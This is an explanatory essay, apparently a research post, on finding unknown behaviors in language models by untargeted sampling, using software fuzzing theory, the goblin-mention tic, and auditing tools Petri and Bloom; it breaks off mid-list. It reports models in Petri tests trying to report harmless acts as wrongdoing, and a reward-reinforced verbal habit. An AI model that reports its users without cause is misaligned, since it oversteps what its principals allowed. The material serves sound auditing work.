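# Untargeted sampling strategies for discovering unknown behaviors in language models

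## Searching for a behavior nobody has described

Untargeted sampling is a way to audit a language model without a description of the fault to look for. The auditor collects a large number of the model's outputs and examines them for anything that should not be there. In most evaluations, by contrast, somebody names a fault, such as false medical advice or help with a cyberattack, writes prompts that might bring it out, and counts how often it appears. That works for faults people have thought of, but training also gives models habits that nobody intended or thought to test for. Software testers have dealt with a similar problem since the late 1980s by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs, and auditors of language models can learn a good deal from them.

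### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company discovered that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, were mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add those two words to the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

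The level did not look especially alarming at that point. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became more frequent again, and a second analysis connected them to one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities. "Nerdy" was a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) used to make the model act as a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response roughly 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

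The cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a score, or reward, pushes a model towards some outputs and away from others. OpenAI compared outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for outputs that mentioned a goblin or gremlin. That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit transferred beyond the prompt, and that later training on the models' own outputs may have reinforced it. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun. In Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI therefore instructed GPT-5.5 to leave the creatures out. Outsiders could read that instruction before the explanation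 because OpenAI had published the prompt earlier the same week, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

A controlled experiment supports the part about transfer, but it also shows that how far a habit spreads depends on the prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small open models to say "goblin", each time under one fixed system prompt, and then measured how often the word came up under other prompts. They repeated this with three further behaviors and 15 training prompts, for 120 trained models in all. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts stayed almost entirely confined to them. The spread tended to be narrower the further the training prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, with correlations of 0.72 for one model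 and 0.59 for the other. These models learned from written examples and OpenAI's from a reward, so the experiment provides evidence about how a habit spreads but little about how the one in OpenAI's models began. An auditor who samples under the default prompt may miss a habit that the model learned under a different one.

### Targeted search and untargeted sampling

For an auditor, a behavior is a recurring pattern in a model's outputs that one can describe in a sentence and recognize again. A single "little goblin" in one answer does not qualify. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts a pattern as a verbal tic only if it appears repeatedly across comparable contexts or recurs within a long conversation. The paper adds that frequency alone is weak evidence, because technical terms need repeating and reassurance is sometimes appropriate. OpenAI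 faced the same problem when it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same tic as "goblin", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A model's behavior space is the set of all behaviors it can show across every input it could receive.

Targeted search means choosing inputs to produce a behavior that someone has already described. OpenAI could not do this until the safety researcher supplied the words to look for. It could then easily count them, compare personalities, and track the rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. Adversarial search, which repeatedly changes inputs to raise a score for bad output, would not have helped in November either, because a gremlin in a metaphor would not be expected to raise a score for harmful content.

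Untargeted sampling doesn't require a description of the behavior, but it still needs inputs. In the goblin case, these were prompts from ChatGPT's users. The mix of inputs that real users send is called the usage distribution, or the operational profile in software testing. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, says its original purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that measurements of reliability reflect real use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an OpenAI research post, argues that some failures arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

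The goblins only partly fit that argument. When OpenAI's employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, without waiting for users to complain. It must have helped that the habit had grown stronger by then, but the employees also knew about it already, and a known oddity is much easier to see. Public complaints are a poor substitute for sampling in any case. As Wu and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many conversations the complaints are drawn from, so they can suggest a behavior without showing how common it is.

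### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing began after a rainy night when noise on a telephone line added stray characters to a researcher's dial-up connection and crashed programs that should have handled them. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe the incident in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program that generated random characters, without targeting any particular kind of bug, and fed its output to 88 standard utilities across seven versions of UNIX. On each version, they could crash or hang between a quarter and a third of the programs, including some that had been through commercial product testing.

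Later fuzzers improve on pure noise by building on inputs that have already proved useful. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out the loop that most of them follow:

1. The tester supplies some seeds, the starting inputs from which the fuzzer makes further ones. For a program that opens pictures, a seed might be a small, valid picture file.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for instance by flipping a few bits.
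3. It runs the program on the mutated input and records what happened.
4. An oracle checks the result. The oracle is whatever decides whether an output is a failure, and in most fuzzing it is simply a crash.
5. If the run was interesting, for example because it executed code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the mutated input as a new seed. If not, it discards it.
6. The loop starts again at the second step, and ends when the fuzzer reaches its goal or runs out of time.

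A black-box fuzzer observes only a program's inputs and outputs. A greybox fuzzer also records some of what happens inside, usually which branches of the code ran, so it can measure coverage, the share of the code that its tests have reached. A directed fuzzer tries to reach a chosen place in the code by giving more mutations to the seeds whose runs came closest to it.

Directed fuzzing, the counterpart of targeted search, also depends on exploration. *SoK* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a 24-hour test in which the directed fuzzer AFLGo spends the first 20 hours looking for new paths of any kind and only the last four working toward its target. It explores first because the original seeds may be far from that target.

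### Where the analogy weakens

An ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it runs on the same file, so a developer can reproduce a crash from the input that a fuzzer saved. A language model, as companies normally run it, picks each word of a reply partly at random. A prompt therefore has some probability of producing the behavior, and one reply without the behavior doesn't show that the prompt never produces it.

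The bigger difference is that odd behavior in a language model doesn't cause a crash. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues class a crash as an implicit oracle, meaning that anyone can tell it is wrong without knowing what the program is for. Miller and colleagues relied entirely on this kind of oracle and counted a run as a success if the program ended normally, whatever it had printed. By that standard, a fluent and quite possibly correct reply with a goblin in it is a success. Barr and colleagues say that the decision falls to a human when no automatic oracle will do, and humans caught the goblins. An auditor with a hundred thousand transcripts will probably hand most of the reading to a judge model, a second language model that labels or scores them.

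Grouping failures is hard even when they are crashes. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs that a popular heuristic had counted as distinct, checked them against the program's later repairs, and found that nine repairs fixed them all. Two strange replies from a language model have no such repair history, and whether they count as one behavior or two depends on how someone words the description.

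Flipping bits in an image file can make a program run new code, but changing a letter in a prompt only adds a typo, and the model will most likely answer as before. The changes that matter are ones like a new topic, language or system prompt, which a fuzzer that edits characters will seldom produce. Software fuzzing also aims mainly at inputs the developer did not foresee. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) requires in its definition that at least some inputs come from outside the range the program expects. But the goblins appeared in everyday conversations, well inside that range.

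### How many samples a rare behavior takes

One part of the theory carries over unchanged, because it concerns sampling in general. Let p be the probability that a single sample shows the behavior. The sample then misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one sighting is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and when p is small the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. A behavior that appears once in 1,000 replies therefore takes about 3,000 samples.

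Doctors use the same rule in reverse. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence and for n above 30 (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares fuzzing with ecology, where a survey of a rain forest picks up the abundant insects and misses many of the rare ones. The abundance of a program behavior is the probability that the fuzzer generates an input showing it. For a language model, the probability p that a sample shows a behavior likewise depends on the way of sampling as well as on the model, so an auditor who changes the source of the prompts changes p.

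Suppose an auditor can sample at most 100,000 responses and draws a new prompt from the usage distribution for each. The model has three faulty behaviors that nobody has described. Behavior A appears in 1 in 1,000 responses, whatever the topic. Behavior B appears in half the responses on one topic, which makes up 1 in 20,000 user prompts. Behavior C appears only when the context includes something users never supply, such as an unusual string in the system prompt.

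| Behavior | p per sample | Samples for a 95% chance of one sighting | Expected sightings in 100,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | practically certain |
| B | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| C | 0 | no number suffices | 0 | 0 |

A sample of 100,000 replies should contain about a hundred examples of behavior A, though somebody still has to notice what they have in common. Behavior B has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, but a single odd reply is easy to dismiss and doesn't show a recurring pattern. The chance of seeing B three or more times is only about 46%. If B never appears, the doctors' rule still allows a true rate of up to 1 in 33,000, so its absence from the sample doesn't rule it out.

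These figures assume that the oracle recognizes every instance and that each sample uses a new prompt. If the oracle catches only half of the instances, p is effectively halved and the auditor needs twice as many samples. If the auditor instead draws 1,000 prompts and collects 100 replies to each, the total number of samples is the same and the expected number of sightings of B is still 2.5. But the chance of seeing B at all falls to about 5%, because the rare topic will probably not be among the 1,000 prompts. The change makes no difference for A.

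An auditor who already suspected that topic could send five prompts about it and have a 97% chance of seeing B. Without the hint, the auditor would need 120,000 samples to do about as well.

For C, the formula gives zero for every n, so a larger budget does not help. Such contexts are easy enough to create by accident, since some of the habits Zhao and colleagues trained into their models hardly appeared outside the one system prompt in which the models learned them. To find such a behavior, the auditor has to take prompts from outside the usage distribution or alter the model.

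## Random sampling and what it costs to beat it

The simplest way to take an untargeted sample is to draw prompts at random from the usage distribution and examine every reply. Much of the effort goes on repetition, because common requests keep coming up. For the three faulty behaviors in the example above, a growing sample brings in the following:

| Samples | Expected sightings of A | Chance of seeing A | Expected sightings of B | Chance of seeing B | Sightings of C |
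|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.025 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.25 | 22% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically certain | 2.5 | 92% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | practically certain | 25 | practically certain | 0 |

By 10,000 samples, the auditor has almost certainly seen A. The remaining 90,000 samples in the budget produce more examples of A and raise the chance of finding B.

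Waeselynck and Thévenod-Fosse (1994), in *An Experimentation with Statistical Testing*, saw a similar slowdown in software from the safety shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Across all their experiments, they found 13 real faults, one in the original component and 12 in a version that a student had written. A run of 5,300 random inputs found five of the 13 in the first 633 tests and nothing new in the remaining 4,667.

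The obvious way to improve on random sampling is for an auditor to list topics, languages and personalities and sample each in turn. Software testers call this partition testing. They divide a program's possible inputs into classes, such as all the inputs that use one feature or follow one path through the code, and run at least one test from each. Testers argued for decades over how much this helps.

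### The dispute over partition testing

Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) trace the disagreement over random testing to two books from the late 1970s in *Proportional sampling strategy*. One book called it probably the poorest testing method, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests. Duran and Ntafos examined the question in *A Report on Random Testing* (1981), and in 1984 they published simulations that surprised many testers.

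They imagined a program whose inputs fall into 25 classes of varying size. Each class had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 5%. This ought to favor partition testing, since a single test in a high-failure class nearly always reveals a failure. The partition tester ran one test per class, and the random tester drew 25 tests from the whole input space. Partition testing was more likely to find a failure, but random testing could match it with 32 tests instead of 25.

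Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this result so counterintuitive that they reran the simulation. With the original settings, partition testing found at least one failure in 68% of trials and random testing in 58%. They then varied the number of classes, the share of faulty classes, and how uniformly the inputs in a class failed. Partition testing still did better, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective.

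A simpler model of theirs helps to explain why the gap is so narrow. Suppose that the inputs fall into K classes of equal size, that all the failures lie in one class, and that the program's overall failure rate is θ. Within the bad class the failure rate is then Kθ, so a partition tester who runs one test per class has a chance Kθ of finding a failure. A random tester with the same number of tests has a chance of

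1 − (1 − θ)^K

When Kθ is small, the two methods have nearly the same chance of finding a failure. With 50 classes and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 5.0% for partition testing and 4.9% for random testing. The gap is widest when every input in the bad class fails, which makes Kθ equal to 1 and partition testing certain to succeed. Random testing's chance then approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as K grows. K random draws miss about 37% of K equal classes because some draws land in classes already sampled. Partition testing's only advantage is that it avoids these repeats.

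### When dividing the inputs pays

Larger gains require sampling more heavily where failures are likely, as Hamlet and Taylor concluded for partition testing. In one of their experiments, random inputs seldom reached 24 of the 25 classes. When the overall failure rate was low, partition testing was clearly better as long as each of those 24 classes had at least a 1% chance that every input in it would fail. When that chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. Hamlet and Taylor therefore suggested "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that have failed before, or that make a designer uneasy.

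Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used proofs instead of simulations in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*. According to Chen and colleagues, they showed that partition testing does at least as well as random testing if the classes are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests. The two methods do equally well if every class also contains the same number of failing inputs. Partition testing can do many times worse than random testing if the inputs are divided poorly and the classes containing failing inputs get too few tests.

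Sampling every personality setting equally could make the goblins easier or harder to find. If ChatGPT had ten settings, "Nerdy" would supply 10% of the responses in an equal sample instead of 2.5%. If the other nine settings shared a single, lower rate of goblins, the sample would contain about three times as many goblins as a random sample of the same size. But if the habit had appeared only under a default setting with 90% of the traffic, equal sampling would have found a ninth as many goblins as random sampling.

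A tester who knows nothing about where the failures are can avoid that loss by giving each class tests in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no other allocation is guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing on every program. The gain is modest. The most refined version of the method, which divides the input space into as many equal classes as there are tests and draws one input from each, beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most on published programs with seeded errors. In the running example, proportional sampling would put exactly five of the 100,000 prompts on B's topic, whereas random sampling puts five there only on average. This would raise the chance of seeing B from 92% to 97%. *PSALM* (2025) extends the method to metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's answers to related inputs are consistent with each other.

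Waeselynck and Thévenod-Fosse tried a compromise called statistical testing. The tester still draws inputs at random, but from a distribution chosen so that the least likely part of the program runs as often as possible. The formula for finding a rare behavior also gives the number of tests needed to reach that part. They found the method more effective than uniform random inputs or a few hand-picked ones. An auditor could similarly sample rare topics more often than users raise them, but would then see less of the common ones.

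*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) called some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing incorrect. Two decades later, Böhme reported that experiments on real programs had confirmed Hamlet and Taylor's view. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how much the tester knows in advance.

Hamlet and Taylor also distinguish searching for failures from gaining confidence in a program. Strange inputs suit the search, but confidence in everyday performance requires a great many tests that resemble everyday use. Being 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs requires about 4.6 million runs without a failure. One clean test in each of 100 classes of input supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however cleverly the tester chose the classes.

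### How much a systematic test may cost

The comparisons so far mostly give both testers the same number of tests. But a systematic test usually takes more effort, because somebody has to work out the classes and construct an input for each. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) asked how much more effort it can take before random testing becomes the better choice.

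The analysis makes assumptions that favor the systematic tester. The inputs fall into k classes, and within each class either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any, so one test per class is enough. The systematic tester samples each class exactly once, in random order, and takes c units of time per test. The random tester takes 1 unit per test but may sample the same class repeatedly. These times include generating the input, running the program and checking the result. Both testers aim for a degree of confidence x, meaning that a share x of all inputs lies in classes they have sampled.

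On average, the systematic tester reaches x after x·k visits, at a total cost of x·k·c. For the random tester, let p_i be the share of inputs in class i:

1. After n random tests, the chance that class i is still unvisited is (1 − p_i)^n, which is at most e^(−n·p_i).
2. The expected share of inputs in unvisited classes is therefore at most the sum of p_i·e^(−n·p_i) over all k classes.
3. Each term in that sum is largest when p_i = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n). The whole sum is thus at most k/(e·n).
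4. This falls to 1 − x when n = k/(e(1 − x)), so the random tester needs at most that many tests.

Setting that number equal to x·k·c gives the limit on the cost of a systematic test:

c = 1/(e·x(1 − x))

Above this limit, random testing reaches x sooner on average. The limit doesn't depend on the number of classes, so it is the same for every program. Böhme and Paul use a longer derivation and state the formula only for x of at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, but the derivation above also works for smaller x. For classes of equal size, they give an exact break-even value, which is −ln(1 − x)/x when the number of classes is large.

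| Confidence x | Cost limit for any program | Break-even cost with equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 37 | 4.7 |

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic tester aiming for 90% confidence has to take less than 41 milliseconds per test to beat random testing. Staying below that limit doesn't guarantee that it will, as the column for equal classes shows.

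### Starting at random and switching later

A random tester finds new classes quickly at first and then slows down, while a systematic tester keeps a steady pace. With 1,000 equal classes, the random tester's first test is sure to reach a new class. Once it has visited 500, its next test has a one in two chance of reaching a new one, and after 900 the chance is one in ten. The expected number of unvisited classes shrinks by the same proportion with each test, so it decays exponentially.

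Böhme and Paul give an example with 15 errors among 1,000 equal classes, in which a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, the random tester has found about eight errors on average and the systematic tester six. After 1,600 units both have found 12, and from then on the systematic tester is ahead.

This suggests a hybrid strategy that begins with random tests and switches to systematic ones when the expected wait for the next new class exceeds c. To predict the wait, the tester fits an exponential curve to the times of earlier discoveries. With k equal classes, the tester switches after finding k(1 − 1/c) of them. Suppose k is 1,000 and c is 100. Visiting every class takes about 7,500 units by random testing alone and 100,000 by systematic testing alone. The hybrid tester finds the first 990 classes by random testing in about 4,560 units and the last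 ten by systematic testing in another 1,000.

Böhme and Paul tested the strategy in 24,000 simulations, with 1,000 classes and four different distributions of class size. Twenty classes contained errors, and small classes were more likely to be among them. The hybrid did about as well as the better of the two pure strategies, or beat both. At 99% confidence, the break-even cost never exceeded 7, far below the limit of 37. But that figure depends on the distributions they chose. The break-even cost would reach the limit for a program with about 97% of its inputs in one class and the rest spread equally over many tiny ones.

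Very unequal classes matter even more when the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. In one of the four distributions, a few classes are huge and most of the others each contain around a millionth of the inputs. After 10,000 tests, the random tester had found fewer than three of the 20 errors. A systematic tester could therefore take up to 100 times as long per test and still find at least as many errors in the same total time. At that limit, it would run only 100 tests, which reach a tenth of the classes and find two errors on average, so both testers miss most of the errors.

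Language models may well resemble this case, but that is an inference, because the simulations used abstract classes and no real software. A few everyday tasks probably make up much of what users send, while any particular combination of topic, language and system prompt is very rare. Faults can be just as narrow, like the habits in Zhao and colleagues' experiment that appeared only with one system prompt.

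### What a probe worth 100 samples must achieve

An auditing agent is a language model that plans its own tests, questions the model under audit and follows up on the answers. If each probe, including the checking, uses as much of the budget as 100 plain samples, the budget of 100,000 samples allows 1,000 probes.

A probe has to be more likely to find a behavior than the 100 samples it replaces. Those samples have a 9.5% chance of showing A, a 0.25% chance of showing B and no chance of showing C. An agent would therefore be an inefficient way to find A, but it needs to find B only once in 400 probes to match random sampling, and any chance of finding C is an improvement.

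Böhme and Paul's limit is less encouraging. At c = 100, random sampling is the first to reach any target below 99.6% confidence that an auditor is likely to set, even if every probe settles a new class. But the remaining 0.4% of a million conversations is 4,000 conversations, and a serious fault could easily be in one of them.

The agent's advantage has to come from judging where to look. Suppose there are 20,000 equally common topics, one of which is B's, and the agent uses each probe to try five prompts on a new topic. With 1,000 probes it has a 4.8% chance of seeing B, compared with 92% for 100,000 random samples. The agent could match random sampling if each probe used only about five samples' worth of budget, but the five prompts would leave almost nothing for planning. It could also match random sampling with its current probes if it ruled out about 95% of the topics without discarding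 B's.

With a longer tail, the agent would beat random sampling, as the systematic tester does in the simulation with tiny classes. If B's topic were a hundred times rarer, at 1 in 2 million prompts, and the list still had 20,000 entries, random sampling would have a 2.5% chance of seeing B and the agent would still have a 4.8% chance, so neither method would be much use.

The agent in this example also looks for only one behavior, while a random sample can reveal any of them. Arcuri and colleagues, cited by Böhme and Paul, showed that random testing scales better with the number of targets than a search that pursues them one by one. That favors plain sampling early in an audit, when the model may have many undiscovered faults. The hybrid rule then determines when to switch to the agent. If every agent probe would find a new behavior, the auditor should switch once plain sampling needs more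 than 100 samples to find the next one, but that threshold rises to 2,000 if only one probe in 20 would.

The ratio of 100 depends on who checks the outputs. Suppose that generating a plain reply costs 1 unit, generating a probe costs 100, and paying a person to check either one costs 20. The totals are 21 and 120, so the probe is less than six times as expensive. Hamlet and Taylor warned that large-scale random testing is impractical without an automatic oracle. An auditor who must pay people to read every transcript has a good reason to use fewer, better samples.

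### Assumptions that fail for language models

Böhme and Paul's systematic tester needs only one test per class because the program always does the same thing with the same input and all inputs in a class behave alike. Neither is true of a model whose output is partly random. Behavior A can appear on any topic, so dividing the prompts by topic can't isolate it. One prompt on each of 20,000 topics would reveal A about 20 times, the same as 20,000 random prompts. Behavior B has its own topic, but a single prompt on that topic misses the behavior half the time.

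In principle, one could get around this by counting the random numbers that determine a language model's choice of words as part of the input. Böhme and Paul allow this for anything that makes a run repeatable, such as the order in which parts of a program execute. A class would then consist of prompts paired with random numbers, and nobody could list such classes in advance. Random sampling doesn't have this problem, because its formula needs only the probability that a sample shows the behavior.

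The assumption sometimes fails even for ordinary software. Waeselynck and Thévenod-Fosse describe one seeded fault that appeared only after two inputs in a particular order, and another that appeared in some runs of the same tests but not in others. The first resembles a language model behavior that emerges only after several turns of conversation.

The cost c is unlikely to stay constant either. Böhme and Paul point out that c tends to rise for systematic tests as the easy classes run out, which favors random testing. They also set aside the oracle problem by assuming that both testers recognize every error they meet. If an agent's follow-up questions make it easier to recognize an odd reply as a fault, their model underestimates the value of the agent's probes.

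Finally, the random tester in the analysis draws uniformly from all possible inputs. For a language model, most of those would be gibberish, so the auditor draws from the usage distribution instead. The analysis still applies as long as both testers choose from the same typical inputs. An agent can also write prompts that no user would send. For example, it could try putting an unusual string in the system prompt, which is what triggers C.

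## Choosing the starting prompts

The prompts an auditor starts from determine which behaviors can appear in the sample. Ordinary user messages will never reveal behavior C, and a list of topics without B's topic will not reveal B. Fuzzers depend on their seeds in the same way, but for years researchers gave seeds little attention. Of the 32 fuzzing papers Klees and colleagues reviewed, 19 gave almost no details of the seeds they used.

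### Empty and valid seeds

Klees and colleagues used three fuzzers to test how much the seed matters: AFL, a popular greybox fuzzer; AFLFast, a later variant of AFL; and AFLNaive, which is AFL with coverage tracking switched off, making it a black-box fuzzer. Each started from either an empty file or one small valid file. The valid file was a generated video for the video converter FFmpeg and a compiled "hello world" program for nm, which lists the names in compiled code. The table gives the median number of crashes after 24 hours for these two programs and for objdump and cxxfilt, which come from the same package as nm.

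| Program | Fuzzer | Empty seed | One valid seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | AFLNaive | 0 | 5,000 |
| FFmpeg | AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg | AFLFast | 369.5 | 129 |
| nm | AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm | AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| objdump | AFL | 6.5 | 5 |
| objdump | AFLFast | 29 | 6 |
| cxxfilt | AFL | 540.5 | 572.5 |
| cxxfilt | AFLFast | 1,400 | 1,364 |

On nm, AFLFast found nearly three times as many crashes as AFL when both started from the empty file, but about the same number when they started from the valid one. On FFmpeg, AFLNaive ranked last with the empty file and first with the valid one. Results also depend on which valid file is used, as AFL and AFLFast found fewer than five crashes on FFmpeg with another valid video. All these figures count crashes that AFL treats as distinct, which greatly overstates the number of bugs, so the differences in bugs found may be much smaller.

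The AFLNaive result is probably the most relevant to language models. A greybox fuzzer can build a working file from nothing because it keeps every mutation that gets further into the program. A fuzzer without that feedback has to start from a working file. An auditor who sees only a model's replies, with no measure of progress, is in much the same position and should start from realistic prompts.

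Even greybox fuzzers can get stuck when they start from a bad seed. In *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*, Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues ran AFLFast for ten hours on readelf, a program that displays the structure of compiled files. AFLFast reached less than 1% of the code when it started from a string of printable characters, and about 38% when it started from one valid file. With a varied set of 366 files, it reached almost no more code than with the one valid file, while AFL++, the maintained successor to AFL, reached about 60%.

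### Reducing a large corpus

Testers often start from a large collection of seeds, called a corpus, much of which is redundant. Herrera and colleagues examined the 62,726 seeds that Google's public fuzzing service held for Suricata, a network monitor. Removing exact duplicates left 31,234, and removing seeds that added no coverage left 145.

This second step is an instance of the set cover problem. Let U be the set of all branches of the code that the corpus reaches, and let each seed stand for the branches that it reaches. The task is to find the smallest group of seeds that together reach all of U. An exact solution can take too long to compute, so many tools settle for an approximate one:

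1. Run every seed and record the branches it reaches.
2. Keep the seed that reaches the most branches not yet covered.
3. Repeat the second step until the kept seeds cover U.

*RandSet* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that greedy selection produces a set at most H(m) times as large as the smallest possible one, where m is the number of branches and H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 10,000 branches, that factor is about 9.8, but the gap is usually far smaller. Herrera and colleagues built a tool that finds exact solutions, and its sets were on average only five seeds smaller than a greedy tool's.

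It is less certain that such a set finds more bugs than seeds picked at random. Rebert, Cha and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing*, used over 650 CPU-days to test six selection algorithms and found 240 bugs in eight applications. They concluded that the choice of algorithm can greatly increase the number of bugs found, but that the fuzzer Peach's method may do no better than random selection. Herrera and colleagues add that Peach's method found the most bugs in those experiments, so random selection presumably did well too. Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *SmartSeed*, also saw no clear advantage over random selection in many cases. By contrast, Herrera, Friedlander and colleagues (2019), in *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing*, report that a random sample of the corpus performed poorly, but they omit the results.

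There is better evidence that some reduction helps when the corpus is huge. In the later study, which used more than 33 CPU-years, Herrera and colleagues gave two fuzzers 120,000 images as seeds for guetzli, an image compressor. Neither fuzzer got through all the seeds in 18 hours, so neither found the bug. Fuzzing with every reduced set found it, and the choice of reduction tool made no significant difference. But with a corpus of only 466 font files, the 2019 study found that the full collection did about as well as the reduced ones.

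Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from spending less time on redundant seeds. An auditor with a million user prompts can save that time by drawing a random sample. Reducing the collection by topic would help only if it made the sample more varied.

### What the reduction discards

Two seeds that reach the same code can differ in usefulness. *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (Qian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toy program that crashes if its input begins with "hello". The program checks the letters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. The corpus contains "abcde", "jello" and an empty string. All three fail at the first letter, so they have the same coverage, and the standard reduction tool afl-cmin keeps only the empty string because it is the smallest, even though changing one letter of "jello" would trigger the crash.

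But "jello" is one letter away from the crash. A fuzzer that tries other first letters needs at most 25 attempts, whereas guessing all five letters of "hello" could take 26^5, or nearly 12 million. Qian and colleagues ran AFL++ 30 times from each seed, for up to 24 hours per run. They also tried "hbcde", which passes the first check and so has higher coverage than "jello".

| Seed | Runs that crashed | Average time to crash |
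|---|---|---|
| "jello" | 30 of 30 | 135 seconds |
| "hbcde" | 30 of 30 | 3,953 seconds |
| "abcde" | 10 of 30 | 31,805 seconds |
| empty string | 9 of 30 | 40,605 seconds |

The effect was much weaker in real software. Qian and colleagues wrote a tool that temporarily disables such checks to see which seeds would get further, and tested it on eight targets. AFL++ found 37 bugs with afl-cmin's selection alone, 39 with the tool's seeds added, and 38 with the same number of random seeds added instead. It found 35 with the smallest sets and 40 with every seed. These corpora had only about 1,000 to 1,300 seeds each, so keeping every seed added little work.

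Fuzzing from a reduced set can also miss a bug by accident. In the 2019 study, Herrera and colleagues traced one bug in the audio program SoX to two seeds that only one reduction tool had kept. Another tool kept three seeds with similar coverage, but the fuzzer gave them less than a third as many runs because of their file names.

Xie and colleagues draw a new random set of seeds every round instead of keeping one fixed set. Each set covers everything the whole corpus covers but contains only about 4% to 6% of its seeds. This increased code coverage over AFL++ by 16.6% on one group of programs and 3.6% on another. On a benchmark with known bugs, the method found up to seven more bugs than the best existing fuzzer.

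An auditor could similarly reduce a collection of user prompts by topic instead of by branch, but a sorting mistake can lower the chance of finding a behavior far more than correct sorting raises it. Suppose the auditor sorts the prompts into 20,000 topics, keeps one prompt from each, and uses the budget of 100,000 samples to draw five replies to each prompt. If B's topic has its own group, the chance of seeing B is 97%, slightly better than the 92% from random sampling. If the sorting merges B's topic with a related one that is nine times as common, the kept prompt has only a one in ten chance of being about B's topic, and the chance of seeing B falls to under 10%. Drawing a new prompt from each group for every reply raises it to 23%, still far below random sampling.

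### Scenarios written by people

Auditors can also write prompts themselves. A handwritten list covers known faults well, and fuzzing provides an extreme example. One benchmark in the later study by Herrera and colleagues came with its own seeds, and three of its bugs appeared without any mutation. The seeds included images that the developers had saved as tests for those bugs.

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, starts from "seed instructions". Each one describes, in ordinary language, a situation to set up or something to try. An auditor model turns the instruction into a conversation with the model under audit (the target). The auditor can write a system prompt, play the user, and make up the results of the target's tool calls. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on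 a fixed list of qualities, such as deception.

A seed instruction sets the subject of a conversation but leaves the wording open, so the same instruction can lead to many different conversations. An instruction such as "Get the target to lie about its mistakes" makes the search targeted because it names the behavior to look for. An untargeted search can instead use an instruction that describes only a situation, such as "Make the target a bookkeeper at a small firm and give it a week of ordinary work", which allows for behaviors the researchers didn't anticipate.

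In Anthropic's first tests with Petri, the tool placed models in fictional companies where they came across apparent wrongdoing. Some models tried to report it even when it was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The instructions had specified whistleblowing as the subject, but reporting harmless acts is stranger than that subject alone suggests.

### Scenarios written by a model

Writing hundreds of situations by hand is slow, so auditors often have a model do it. Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, starts from a description of a behavior and works in four stages:

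1. Understanding: a model works out what counts as the behavior and why it matters.
2. Ideation: it writes a varied set of scenarios, each describing a plausible interaction in which it expects the behavior to appear.
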